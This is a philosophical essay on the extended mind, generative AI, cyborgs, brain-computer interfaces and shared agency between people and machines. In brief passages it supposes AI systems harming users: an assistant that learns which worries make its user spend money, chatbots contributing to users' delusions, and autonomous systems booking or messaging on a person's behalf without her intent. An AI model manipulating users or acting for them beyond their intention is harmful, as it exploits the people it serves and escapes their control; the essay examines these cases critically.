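### Coupled to a mind or part of one?

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind of confusing being coupled to a process, where the thing and the process affect each other, with being part of that process. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil coupled to a mathematician must think that two and two make four. A thing also isn't part of a person's mind just because the person would do worse without it. A diver who loses her air supply will soon stop thinking, but her air tank is not part of her mind.

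This objection is not decisive, because the case for Otto rests less on coupling than on the role that the entry plays in guiding what he does, and air tanks don't play that role. Adams and Aizawa therefore also need to explain what the notebook lacks. They say that mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper has only the meaning that people's conventions give it. Clark answered with an imaginary Martian whose biological memory stores pictures of pages of text. Those words get their meaning from convention, as Otto's do, yet everyone would count the pictures as part of the Martian's mind. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the pictures become thoughts only when the Martian reads them.

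O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis on the extended mind, concludes that this exchange has stalled. He argues that even if every mental state must have meaning of its own, that cannot settle whether a device forms part of the mind or only enables it to work. He advises supporters of the extended mind to look for a different mark of the mental, perhaps in enactivism. This is the view that the mind is explained by an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and that it does not work by representing them. But enactivism would be an odd way to defend the claim about Otto, because his case depends on a notebook that represents a street address.

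Robert Rupert offers a more modest alternative, which philosophers call embedded cognition. He accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings when they think, but does not count those surroundings as part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) explains that supporters of the extended mind add only the claim that some of those surroundings are literally part of the mind.

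Rupert also pointed to ways a notebook differs from human memory. People remember a word better if they had to come up with it themselves, and old associations can get in the way of learning new ones. A notebook has neither feature. An old address on page ten, for example, doesn't make it harder to write a new one on page eleven. Otto's notebook therefore counts as part of his mind if a device only has to store information that guides action, but not if it has to work the way psychologists find human memory does.

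A later group of theorists, including John Sutton, decided that the match didn't matter. A notebook is useful because, unlike memory, it keeps a sentence exactly as its owner wrote it. *Enacting Media* quotes Clark making the same point, that external structures "complement our individual cognitive profiles". Rupert's list of differences is then no objection, because this view expects a useful device to differ from memory. But without the match, there is no longer a fairly clear test for what belongs to the mind. A library and a good travel agent also complement a person's memory, and few people would call them parts of her mind.

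Richard Heersmink replaced the test with a set of scales, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) summarise in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. The scales include how information flows between person and device, how reliable and durable the link is, how much the person trusts the device, how far she has tailored it to herself, and how much using it has changed how she thinks. A well-used personal notebook scores high on most of these, while a street map on a museum wall scores low. The scales allow a more exact description than "part" or "not part", but they don't show at what point a device becomes part of its user's mind.

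Measuring how closely a person and a device are connected doesn't settle the question either. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) suggests using the mutual information between a person's and an AI system's decisions over time, which is roughly how well one could predict either's decisions from the other's. A timid employee and a domineering boss would score very high on this measure but still have two minds. Adams and Aizawa's objection that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it therefore fully applies here.

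Miłkowski and colleagues think researchers gain little from asking such yes-or-no questions about the mind and should instead model how brains, bodies and devices work together. This is probably good advice for psychologists, who can describe everything Otto does with his notebook without deciding whether it is part of his mind. Anyone judging what a vandal did to Otto by burning the notebook would find it harder to leave that question open.

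### Does generative AI extend its user's mind?

Clark still defends the extended mind and now applies it to generative AI. In a short article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he presents it as the latest case of a basic human habit of building "hybrid thinking systems", which fits his older description of people as natural-born cyborgs. He has also proposed "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as a set of critical practices for ensuring that handing over thinking to a device improves people's own thinking rather than degrading it.

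Hygiene is hard to combine with automatic endorsement, because a person who examines every answer doesn't endorse any of them automatically. Clark could reply that the care should come earlier, as when Otto is careful about what he writes down and can then trust it when he looks it up. That works for a notebook because Otto sees each entry before he relies on it. The user of a language model can choose the product carefully, but she can't inspect its future answers.

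#### Models with notebooks of their own

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, use a technique that makes models more like Otto. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a separate store of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them in its answer without further training. They apply the technique to Clark's writings to build Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about the extended mind. They then ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system.

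Whether a model's store is part of the model is a question about the model's boundaries, not the user's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares a notebook to the stores in which AI agents keep logs, facts and past conversations. In both comparisons, the machine is in the position of Otto, the person who relies on the notebook. Even if the store is part of the model, it doesn't follow that the model is part of its user.

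*The Library Theorem* (2026), which also applies the idea to models, adds the sensible restriction that an external store extends a system only while the system consults it. A model that already has an answer from its training may answer without consulting the store, in which case the store does not extend the model. The same restriction would apply to Otto. If he became so sure of an address that he stopped looking it up, and the notebook gave a different one, the notebook would no longer contain what he believed.

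Retrieval can still strengthen the case for counting the device as part of the user's mind if the store contains her notes. She wrote and endorsed them, so they meet the fourth condition. But she reads the model's answer rather than the notes themselves, and the answer may repeat a note word for word, leave out a qualification or combine two notes into something she never thought.

#### Consulted, not extended

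A device counts as part of its user's mind only if she trusts it automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best users of language models don't meet this condition. Language models make mistakes that sound very confident, so a competent user checks what they produce. For her, the model is a source to consult rather than an extension of her mind.

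Their evidence that models are overconfident includes a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, in which models mostly rated their confidence between 80 and 100 per cent, however accurate they were. That study is too old to be much evidence about current models. The argument also depends on how often a particular system is wrong about a particular kind of question. Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator, and if a model became as dependable at some task, a competent user would have no reason to check its work on that task either.

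The third condition concerns what a person actually does, whether or not she should. A careless user who believes everything a model tells her meets it and a careful user doesn't, so the model is more likely to be part of the careless user's mind. Clark and Chalmers could accept this awkward consequence, since gullible people have beliefs too, and something can be part of a person's mind without being reliable. They could add that a memory is part of a person's mind even if she sometimes checks it against a receipt or a friend's account. Whether a device is part of its user's mind seems to depend on whether she checks it routinely or only occasionally.

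It is harder to accept for people who recommend making AI part of the self. Gutoreva and colleagues want a person and an AI system to form one thinking unit in which each constrains the other. They warn against "cognitive surrender", meaning handing over judgement without reflection. If Otto is the standard, though, the constant vigilance they ask for is a reason to think the system is still outside the person.

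Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. On this account, saying that an AI system extends a person's abilities doesn't automatically endorse it. Extenders are more capable than notebooks and calculators and adapt to the user, so her own abilities may decline, she may come to depend on the extender, and someone may manipulate her through it. For example, an assistant that writes her reminders could learn which of her worries make her spend money.

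This describes how people use language models much better than Otto's notebook does, but it also weakens the claim. An entry in the notebook counted as Otto's belief, and not just something he had read, partly because he trusted it. Without trust, an extender is hard to tell apart from a capable adviser who is always available.

#### A colleague who finishes the sentence

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the whole family of theories assumes too passive a device. A notebook does nothing on its own, and even when a potter works out the shape of a pot by handling the clay, the clay only responds and only the potter has a purpose. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements, using the history of pottery and everything this potter has made, so that purposeful changes can come from the clay as well as the potter.

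Their other example is a smart racket that improves a player's game by anticipating her intentions and correcting her stroke, to an extent she doesn't fully notice. The racket may feel like part of her arm because nothing interrupts the flow of play. Many theorists treat this feeling as a sign that a device belongs to its user, but it is poor evidence that the device does only what its user intends.

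Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the new situation "midtended" cognition, because it lies between what a person intends from within and what an external thing contributes. They begin with a speaker who is describing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and can't find a word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it. The speaker already held the opinion and now makes the word their own. A system trained on a person's letters and papers could offer them such words throughout the day.

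They describe these exchanges by their width and depth. Width is how much context the system responds to, from a single letter to a person's whole history. Depth is how finely the contributions of person and machine alternate. Midtended cognition is in the middle of the depth scale, finer than a conversation in which people exchange complete remarks but coarser than the activity of neurons. They think it is closer to social thinking than to using a notebook, though it differs from both. They count the system's interventions as part of the user's own creative process.

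The colleague in their example is a problem for that last step, because nobody thinks he became part of the speaker's mind by supplying one word. Software that supplies a word every few seconds helps her more often, but it isn't obvious why that should make the software part of her mind. The example is also easy because the speaker already held the opinion. If the system suggests an opinion she never considered and she accepts it because it sounds like her, her acceptance is weaker evidence that the thought was hers.

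Clark and Chalmers wouldn't necessarily rule the colleague out. They think one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could store the other's beliefs, and they cite a newspaper report about Nell Wooden, who remembered people's names for her husband, the basketball coach John Wooden. She was obviously an agent herself, so on their view a machine could also be an agent, with its own goals, and still be part of its user's memory. But Clark keeps the person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the organism, and especially its brain, "remains the core and currently the most active element". That is plainly true of Otto and his notebook, but less clearly true of a person who types one line and receives ten pages. Some writers already discuss machines that use people as their extension.

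### What follows if the device is part of the person?

Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is there. On this view, he is wrong in the same way Inga would be if she misremembered, rather than misled by his notebook.

This changes how people would describe some mistakes. Unlike a tourist who gets a wrong address from a stranger, Twin Otto has nobody else to blame. If a doctor gives the wrong dose because she once typed the wrong figure into her phone, her mistake is a lapse of memory on the strong reading. She is also responsible on the tool view, since she made the entry. The two views differ if a faulty software update has altered the figure. On the tool view her phone has failed, while on the strong reading she has a false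 belief about the dose.

Even so, the supplier doesn't escape blame. People blame one another for careless beliefs, but not usually for beliefs that someone else planted without their knowledge. A surgeon who altered Inga's memory would wrong her more seriously than a stranger who gave her bad directions. So if the phone is part of the doctor's mind, a company that carelessly corrupts its contents has arguably done something worse than sell a defective product.

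*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) examines so-called AI psychosis, in which people develop delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and treats the delusions as distributed across the person and the system. If that is right, calling such a delusion the user's lapse alone would be misleading, because the company that designed how the chatbot responds contributed to it.

The argument is harder to defend for machines that act by themselves. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals might store her desires as well as her beliefs. By the same reasoning, a machine could store some of the physician's goals and beliefs, act on them overnight and book a patient too late. On the strong reading, the physician made that booking herself while she slept. Few people would accept that she did it in the way she does things when awake, probably because nothing she was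 aware of guided the booking or could have stopped it. This suggests that storing a person's beliefs and desires is not enough to make a machine's actions hers.

Damaging a device also seems more serious if the device is part of a person. Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Otto's notebook is worth only a few dollars, but burning it would destroy most of what he knows, so it would be callous to treat this as ordinary vandalism.

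But Rupert can say so too. A thief who takes a wheelchair from someone who can't walk does harm far beyond the wheelchair's price, and people can see this without believing that the wheelchair is part of its owner's body. Dependence explains most of the seriousness. The strong reading makes the wrong an injury instead of a loss of property, and perhaps calls for stricter rules about consent. Even then, the harm depends a good deal on whether the owner can replace what was lost, so Otto would lose only an afternoon to the fire if he kept a copy of his notebook at home.

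The difference might matter more for privacy. In many countries the police can search a diary with a warrant but can't force a suspect to tell them what she remembers. If some of her files are literally her memories, it is hard to see why they should get weaker protection than the memories in her head. But a court would have to decide which files qualify, and Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

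Otto's notebook also differs from current devices because nobody else can rewrite it remotely. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out that people have handed some of their memory and navigation to smartphones, while technology companies keep considerable control over how the phones work and what data they collect. On the strong reading, a company that changes the software changes how its customers think, and one that withdraws a service takes away a mental ability. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to make changes like these, and clicking "accept" on an update seems a poor substitute for that consent.

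Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) report in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 people and caused a considerable backlash. Users said that something in their exchanges with the model had mattered to them, and critics treated these statements as evidence of unhealthy dependence. The users' distress was evidently real, but it doesn't show that they had lost part of their minds, since people also grieve when a friend moves away. To support the claim that the model had been part of their minds, one would need to know what they could no longer remember or work out without it.

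A company might also change the contents of a device without telling its owner. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that someone else had secretly written in his notebook, and they give no firm answer. If a belief requires past endorsement, he wouldn't believe it until he had read and accepted it, so a company could delete its customers' beliefs but couldn't plant new ones directly. Without that requirement, a company could change a customer's beliefs by editing her saved notes while she slept. In either case, she can object only if she notices the change, and she is unlikely to notice if she automatically endorses whatever she finds in her notes.

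## What does it mean to merge with a machine?

Otto has to open his notebook and read it before he can use it, whereas a pacemaker monitors and corrects a patient's heartbeat without her attention. The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", originally meant a body with devices like the pacemaker. It has since acquired several other meanings, some broad enough to include anyone who uses a tool as simple as a pencil.

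### The astronaut's pump

Clynes and Kline (1960) introduced the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space*. They thought it made more sense to adapt astronauts' bodies to space than to take an earthly environment along for them. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water with it.

The human body already keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady without conscious effort, which physiologists call homeostasis. Clynes and Kline wanted devices that would join in this work. By a cyborg they meant an organism and its added components working unconsciously as one self-regulating system. One of their examples is a loop that controls blood pressure:

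1. a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure;
2. a mechanism compares the reading with a reference value that suits the conditions in space;
3. the difference determines how much of a drug an implanted pump releases;
4. the drug changes the pressure, and the sensor measures it again.

Researchers had already implanted the pump under the skin of rats, and some models could release as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Other proposals, such as a fuel cell that would make breathing unnecessary, were much further off.

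An astronaut who had to keep making adjustments just to stay alive would, in their words, become "a slave to the machine". Automatic devices would leave him free to explore and think. The original cyborg is therefore less of a merger than the word now suggests. The pump becomes part of a self-regulating body but, like the astronaut's liver, plays no part in his decisions.

Clynes and Kline made one exception. They expected that an astronaut might become psychotic on a long voyage and refuse medication because he didn't believe he was ill, so they wanted a companion on board, or someone on earth, to be able to release the drug remotely. Another person would then control the pump in the astronaut's body.

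### A political figure

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway (1991) uses the word for a different purpose. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, she calls the cyborg an "ironic political myth" that stands for the breakdown of the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical.

Donna Haraway wrote "A Cyborg Manifesto" mainly for American socialists and feminists. She thought many of them opposed modern technology by appealing to an imagined natural body, or looked for an essence that all women share. The cyborg has no natural origin to return to, so it suited the politics she preferred, in which people who differ choose to form coalitions. She also saw dangers in cyborgs, which came partly out of militarism, and warned that a cyborg world could mean a "grid of control" over the whole planet.

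Haraway's essay is poor support for the claim that a person and a machine form one agent. She says that "we are cyborgs" and that machines have become "disturbingly lively", but she doesn't set out what a device must do to become part of a person, or when a machine acts. Her request that people take responsibility for how they construct boundaries is more useful, because a company might call its implant part of the patient when the implant makes a mistake, and company property when somebody asks for the data.

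Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond cyborgs* that the idea of the cyborg still separates the individual from the community. They propose the "cybork", meaning work that people and machines do together within a shared practice. This concept may help someone designing a workplace, but it is less useful to a patient whose implant speaks a sentence she didn't mean, because she needs to know whether the sentence counts as hers.

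### Ihde's four relations and Verbeek's two

Don Ihde distinguished looking through glasses from reading a thermometer and developed a notation for such differences. An arrow shows what someone's experience is directed at. Philosophers call this directedness "intentionality", which is broader than intending to do something. A dash marks an unspecified connection, and brackets group things that belong together. Verbeek's *Cyborg intentionality* (2008) sets out Ihde's four relations and adds the last two in this table.

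| Relation | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Looking through glasses |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading a thermometer |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Taking money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (– technology – world) | Living with a refrigerator that switches itself on and off |
| Cyborg | (human/technology) → world | Seeing with the help of an implanted chip |
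| Composite | human → (technology → world) | Looking at a radio telescope's image of a star |

Verbeek's notation for the cyborg relation replaces the dash in the embodiment relation with a slash. He argues that we can still distinguish a person's share in an experience from the device's when the device is a pair of glasses or a hearing aid, but not when it is an implant, because the person and the implant have become a new entity that experiences the world.

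Verbeek writes the composite relation with an arrow instead of a dash between technology and world, because devices are directed at the world in ways of their own. A sound recorder, for example, picks up background noise that a person listening to a voice ignores. Verbeek also describes the Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans, who photographs landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours. Passing animals and ripples on the water leave no trace, so his pictures show a scene that no human eye could see.

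A device's directedness toward the world doesn't make it an agent. By List and Pettit's conditions for agency, a recorder perhaps represents its surroundings, but it has no goals for how they should be and never acts to change them. A composite relation therefore falls well short of partnership, even though Verbeek describes the device's directedness as working "in cooperation with" the user's.

The cyborg relation has problems too. Verbeek's examples include antidepressants, artificial heart valves and pacemakers as well as implants for vision. A heart valve changes a person's body, but it isn't clear why it should change who or what experiences the world. The cochlear implant should be an easier case because it restores hearing, and the FutureLearn course lists it as an example of fusion. But *Embodying a translation technology* examines the implant using Ihde's and Verbeek's concepts and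 finds that the wearer's relation to her world "defies easy categorization".

*Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* raises a more general objection. Ihde's tradition holds that people and technologies shape each other, so neither comes first. But a relation in which the two merge seems to assume that something purely human existed before the technology arrived.

For autonomous machines, the most useful criticism of Ihde is about action. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, points out that Ihde defines embodiment as perceiving through a device, but that some of his examples don't fit this definition. A practised driver knows that her car will get through a narrow gap, but she doesn't feel the walls through the bodywork. Brey draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that a skilled user incorporates an object into her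 "body schema", her unreflective sense of where her body is and what it can do. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without searching, just as she knows where her fingers are. Brey therefore separates devices through which people perceive from devices through which they act, and accepts that many do both.

Even with this correction, none of the six relations describes the physician's booking system very well. The closest is the background relation, since the system works while she attends to something else. But the system also makes decisions about her patients, which a refrigerator running in the background doesn't do.

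### Have people always been cyborgs?

Andy Clark's description of people as natural-born cyborgs makes implants seem much less novel. *Cyborgs-R-Us* (Levy, 2004) reports his example of chimpanzees, which can tell whether two objects are the same or different. Only chimpanzees that have learned to use physical tokens for "same" and "different" can also sort pairs of pairs, because they then only have to compare the tokens. Clark suggests that words help people in the same way, and that people can think as they do because they have always relied on things outside their brains.

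Levy agrees. When the engineer Kevin Warwick proclaimed himself the world's first cyborg, Levy replied that Warwick was about 100,000 years late. Levy thinks people who fear that implants will destroy human nature have overlooked how much language and writing already shaped it.

In *Cyborgs, Between Organology and Phenomenology*, Hoquet (2018) reserves the word "cyborg" for an organism with mechanical parts grafted onto its organic ones. He calls a tool-using organism an "organorg", which can pick up an instrument, exchange it for another and throw it away. A cyborg can't properly be said to "use" its mechanical parts, just as people don't normally say that they use their kidneys.

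Levy accepts that "cyborg" has a narrower meaning, but he doubts that being a cyborg in that sense has much to offer. Nobody needs built-in infrared vision if they can carry infrared binoculars, and a pocket computer can store information with less trouble than a memory chip in the brain. The performance artist Stelarc wears a third hand, which he controls through sensors on his abdomen and legs. After years of practice, he can write with it and moves it without thinking about the muscles involved. If people can learn to use a detachable device this naturally, surgery seems unnecessary.

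He also thinks Clark expects too much of instant access to information. Someone with a dictionary projected onto her retina can look up a word at once, but knowing what a word means includes being able to use it properly, and a definition doesn't give her that skill.

Levy's argument is convincing for healthy people who want new gadgets, but not for a patient with a pacemaker, which she can't replace with something in her pocket, or for a person who can no longer control her muscles well enough to operate a pocket computer. Torres (2010) notes in *(Post)Human-Technology Relations* that becoming a cyborg need not enhance anyone. An artificial leg may work no better than the leg it replaces.

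Hoquet's distinction is more helpful than Clark's claim, because calling everybody a cyborg doesn't distinguish a pacemaker from a pencil. But people use some grafted devices and not others. A pacemaker patient doesn't use her device in any ordinary sense, whereas someone with electrodes in her brain may use them to choose her words. One person interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* said, "I can make a machine do it," which is how people talk about tools, even when the tool responds to their brain activity.

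### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands or words without relying on the user's muscles. The interfaces in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) have three main stages. First, small grids of 64 electrodes sit in the part of the brain that controls movement, and a computer measures the electrical activity at each electrode every 10 or 20 milliseconds. Next, a decoder trained on recordings of the user saying known sentences estimates which speech sounds she is producing. Finally, a language model uses statistics about which words tend to follow one another to turn the sounds into a likely sentence.

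The user completes the interface's feedback loop when she sees or hears the result and responds to it. With the astronaut's pump, by contrast, feedback bypasses the person's attention. An attentive user of the interface is the part of the system most likely to catch an error.

Most speech interfaces require users to try to speak aloud, which is tiring for someone with paralysis. Kunz and colleagues tested whether silently imagined speech could be used instead. Their four participants could no longer speak intelligibly, one because of a stroke and three because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In the motor cortex, imagining a word produced a weaker version of the pattern produced by trying to say it. They also found a separate signal, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension, that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it.

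The researchers then gave three participants whole sentences to imagine, and the system decoded the sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26 to 54 per cent. The participants still preferred imagined speech, because it took less effort and looked more natural to others.

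The researchers could calculate these rates because they knew what each participant was supposed to say, but at home only the user knows what she meant to say.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for thoughts that nobody had asked the participants to put into words. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers the system decoded tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought freely about something like a favourite film quotation, the system produced mostly gibberish and could not form complete, intelligible sentences. The counting result is still surprising, because two years earlier, in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) had judged it "highly unlikely" that private inner speech would appear in the brain's signals for articulation.

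The team tried two ways of keeping such thoughts private. For interfaces that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they haven't yet tested it in live use. For interfaces that decode imagined speech, they added a password. The system stays locked until the user imagines a phrase she is unlikely to think of by accident, such as "as above, so below" (Stanford Medicine, 2025). In live tests, the system correctly identified whether the user had imagined the password 98.75 per cent of the time. That is impressive, but it comes from one participant, and one mistake in 80 attempts would give the same figure. The password also only unlocks the system, and doesn't separate the thoughts the user wants to share from the others once decoding has begun.

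### Whose sentence is it?

Suppose a nurse asks a patient who speaks through such an interface whether her visitors may stay. The patient silently says "don't let them stay", but the system drops the first word and outputs "let them stay". That output depends on her attempt to speak, but she has not invited anyone to stay, just as she would not have if a careless interpreter had left out the word.

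Now suppose that she says nothing but thinks, "I wish they would leave." The system decodes the thought perfectly and speaks it aloud, but she hasn't told her visitors anything. The system has exposed her thought, which is a different wrong from misquoting her. Sankaran and colleagues reserve "imagined speech" for words that a person means to communicate and call the rest "internal speech". An interface meant to convey what its user says has to pick up imagined speech and leave internal speech alone.

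Language models complicate matters further because they alter uncertain words to fit common patterns, as autocorrect does on a phone. Sankaran and colleagues accept that this could shift a message towards what people usually say, but they defend it because current decoders make so many errors that the correction brings the output closer to what the user meant. This is a good argument for the average message. It is weaker for a patient who wants to say something unusual, since a model trained on common sentences is probably most likely to go wrong there.

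A model could also finish a user's sentences. As with the colleague who offered the word "abstruse", this matters little if the user had already decided what to say, and more if she accepts a suggestion only because accepting is easier.

*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* asks whether every movement someone makes through an interface is an intentional action. It uses two conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele: the person's intention must accurately represent the movement, and the person must guide how it is carried out. It also draws on John Searle's view that an intention must be the immediate cause of the action. Its example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move chess pieces on a screen with his brain signals. Suppose a player pictures a bishop move just to see where it would lead, and the software makes the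 move. The move matches what he pictured, and his thought caused it, but he hadn't decided to play it.

These cases suggest three conditions for saying that a decoded act is the person's own:

1. **Intention.** She meant to produce this output and had not merely thought of it.
2. **Feedback.** She can perceive what the system is doing soon enough to compare it with what she meant.
3. **Veto.** She can stop or correct the output before it takes effect.

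The third condition requires a veto because current decoders get many words wrong, whereas a healthy speaker's mouth seldom produces a sentence that she didn't form. Speakers can't take back what they have said, yet their words still count as their own. If an interface became as dependable as a voice, its user could also do without a veto in casual conversation.

But a veto takes time. Sankaran and colleagues note that an interface that speaks almost as fast as its user tries to speak leaves her no chance to correct a message before it is spoken, so she has to correct it afterwards by saying something more. They recommend letting users decide how much speed to give up for accuracy on each occasion. For legal testimony, a user could confirm each message with a signal that the system rarely misreads, such as an attempted hand movement. Her confirmation could make a sentence hers even if the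 model had written part of it, as a manager is responsible for a letter she signs but didn't draft.

Users' sense of agency partly follows these conditions. According to the interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, effort alone doesn't make people feel that they caused the result. They feel this more when the output is what they had in mind and when they think of the interface as a tool that would have done nothing without them. But the feeling is weak evidence about responsibility, because people like to disown their failures.

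### Who answers for a decoded act?

Researchers and the public tend to hold the user responsible. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* cites a survey by Nijboer and colleagues in which most researchers in the field said users are responsible for the actions and messages they produce through an interface. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that Jennifer Schmid and colleagues found strong support for the same view in a German survey. Another study by the same team found that users themselves tend to deny responsibility, at least for failed or harmful acts.

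The users' excuse is fair if the decoder misread them, but it is hard to check because nobody else knows what they intended. Schmid and colleagues conclude that society needs consistent rules. This seems right, because without such rules the outcome will depend on whom people believe.

The writers whom the review discusses disagree about whether the user is responsible for unintended acts. Some compare her to a driver, a parent or a dog owner, and hold her responsible for what the interface does. Others treat an unintended act as a defect in the device. The parent and dog-owner comparisons are odd if the user and her interface have merged, because children and dogs are separate agents. The driver comparison is better, but a driver can brake and can usually do without the car. A user who cannot stop the interface and has no other good way to speak has a much weaker duty to answer for its errors.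 Her duty is stronger if she knows that the system often garbles numbers and still uses it to dictate a drug dose without checking the result.

The review *Identifying Thematics in a Brain-Computer Interface Research* raises but does not answer the question of who is responsible once such systems become partly autonomous. Suppose the patient's interface can also send messages by itself, and overnight it replies to her sister in words the patient would probably have used. The reply meets none of the three conditions, so it is no more the patient's own act than a booking made overnight is the physician's. The electrodes in her brain do not change this, although she may be responsible for having switched the function on.

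#### When the maker can change the device

The astronaut's pump raised the possibility that someone else could control a device inside a person's body. A speech interface gives its supplier a less obvious kind of control. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model with a version trained on more polite text, and the patient's blunt refusals start to come out as hesitant requests. Her intentions and brain activity haven't changed, so the supplier caused the difference and should answer for it. She adopts the softer wording, and becomes partly responsible for it, only if she notices it and lets it stand.

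Saying that person and device have merged would hide this, because if the software were part of her, the new politeness would look like a change in her manner. Verbeek says that nobody can separate the human share from the technological one in a cyborg relation, but engineers can do so at least in part with current speech interfaces. Kunz and colleagues decoded the counting task with two language models, a simple one that ignored context and a larger one that used it. A supplier could run the same recording through the old and new software and compare the sentences. For a disputed message, this is possible only if someone has kept the recording and both versions of the software, and a supplier that expects blame has little reason to volunteer them. The supplier should therefore have a duty to keep these records, and the patient should be able to have someone independent examine them.

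She also needs a way to stop the device. In the experiments, the signals left each participant's head through a cable, which a helper could presumably unplug. Stanford Medicine expects fully implanted, wireless hardware within a few years, which would remove this safeguard. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users switch decoding on and off with a reliable brain signal or with a movement they can still make, such as a glance or a foot movement. Using a movement is safer if she can manage it, because a faulty decoder update could also disable an off switch that relies on decoding her brain signals.

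## What would a machine need in order to act together with a person?

When a person and a machine merge, only one agent is left. A partnership needs two agents that act together. Suppose Anna and Ben walk side by side from the station to the park because they happen to be going there at the same pace. They may even take care not to bump into each other. If they had agreed to go for a walk together, an onlooker might see the same movements, but only then would they be doing something together. Philosophers call this joint action or shared agency, and most explain it by a shared intention.

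The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from John Searle. People scattered around a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. The dancers are acting together, but the people running from the rain are acting separately. So smooth coordination between a machine and a person doesn't show that the two are acting together.

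### Bratman's conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds a shared intention out of ordinary individual ones. As Köhler sets out the account, Anna and Ben share an intention to go for a walk if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they go for a walk, and Ben intends that they go for a walk;
2. each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together;
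3. all this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The second condition requires that the two people's plans fit together. Two people who both intend to paint a house together don't meet it if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Each must also be ready to adjust if the plans stop fitting, so a match by luck isn't enough. But they don't need the same reasons. Politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

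These conditions include nothing about biology, feelings or obligations. Köhler therefore thinks that minimal agents could meet them in principle, and on a functionalist view of the mind a machine could too. The machine would need a state that plays the role of an intention, and that intention would have to be about what both it and the person do, not just its own part. Common knowledge is probably the hardest condition for a simple machine to meet. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a cat represents where the cat is, but nothing about what the cat knows.

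### Obligations, we-intentions and bosses

Margaret Gilbert thinks joint action also involves what the walkers owe each other. If Ben turns down a side street without a word, Anna can complain, but she couldn't complain about a stranger who did the same. On her account, people begin a joint action by openly expressing that they are ready to commit to it jointly. The commitment obliges each of them to do their part, and no one can cancel it alone. That last requirement may be too strong, since people sometimes drop out of shared activities without asking.

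Köhler concludes that current AI could not act jointly on this account even in principle, because only moral agents can have obligations. His argument excludes minimal agents, whether or not they are machines, so a future machine that could understand reasons and answer for its actions would qualify. The account also excludes small children, which counts against it, because a father and his two-year-old who build a tower of bricks seem to be doing it together.

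Gilbert also allows a shared intention to outlast the private ones. If two hikers heading for a summit each secretly decide to stop halfway, on her view they still share the intention to reach the top until they call it off. So lacking a private intention wouldn't by itself disqualify a machine, but a machine also can't owe anybody anything, which her account requires.

Searle thinks that people who act together have a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He doubts that anyone can explain these we-intentions in terms of individual ones. His counterexample is a graduating class of business students who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to help humanity by selfishly pursuing a career, and each believes that the others will do the same, but they aren't cooperating.

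Searle considers we-intentions a biological phenomenon, so in his view no computer could have one. Köhler adds that the account would be of little use here even without the biological claim, because if a we-intention can't be explained in simpler terms, there is no clear test for whether a machine has one.

Searle's account helps explain how people talk about machines. He thinks a person can have a we-intention whatever anyone else is doing. A man might think "we are pushing the car" while the person next to him is only stretching his calves against it. Similarly, someone who tells a chatbot "we're nearly finished" may sincerely mean "we", even if the chatbot intends nothing.

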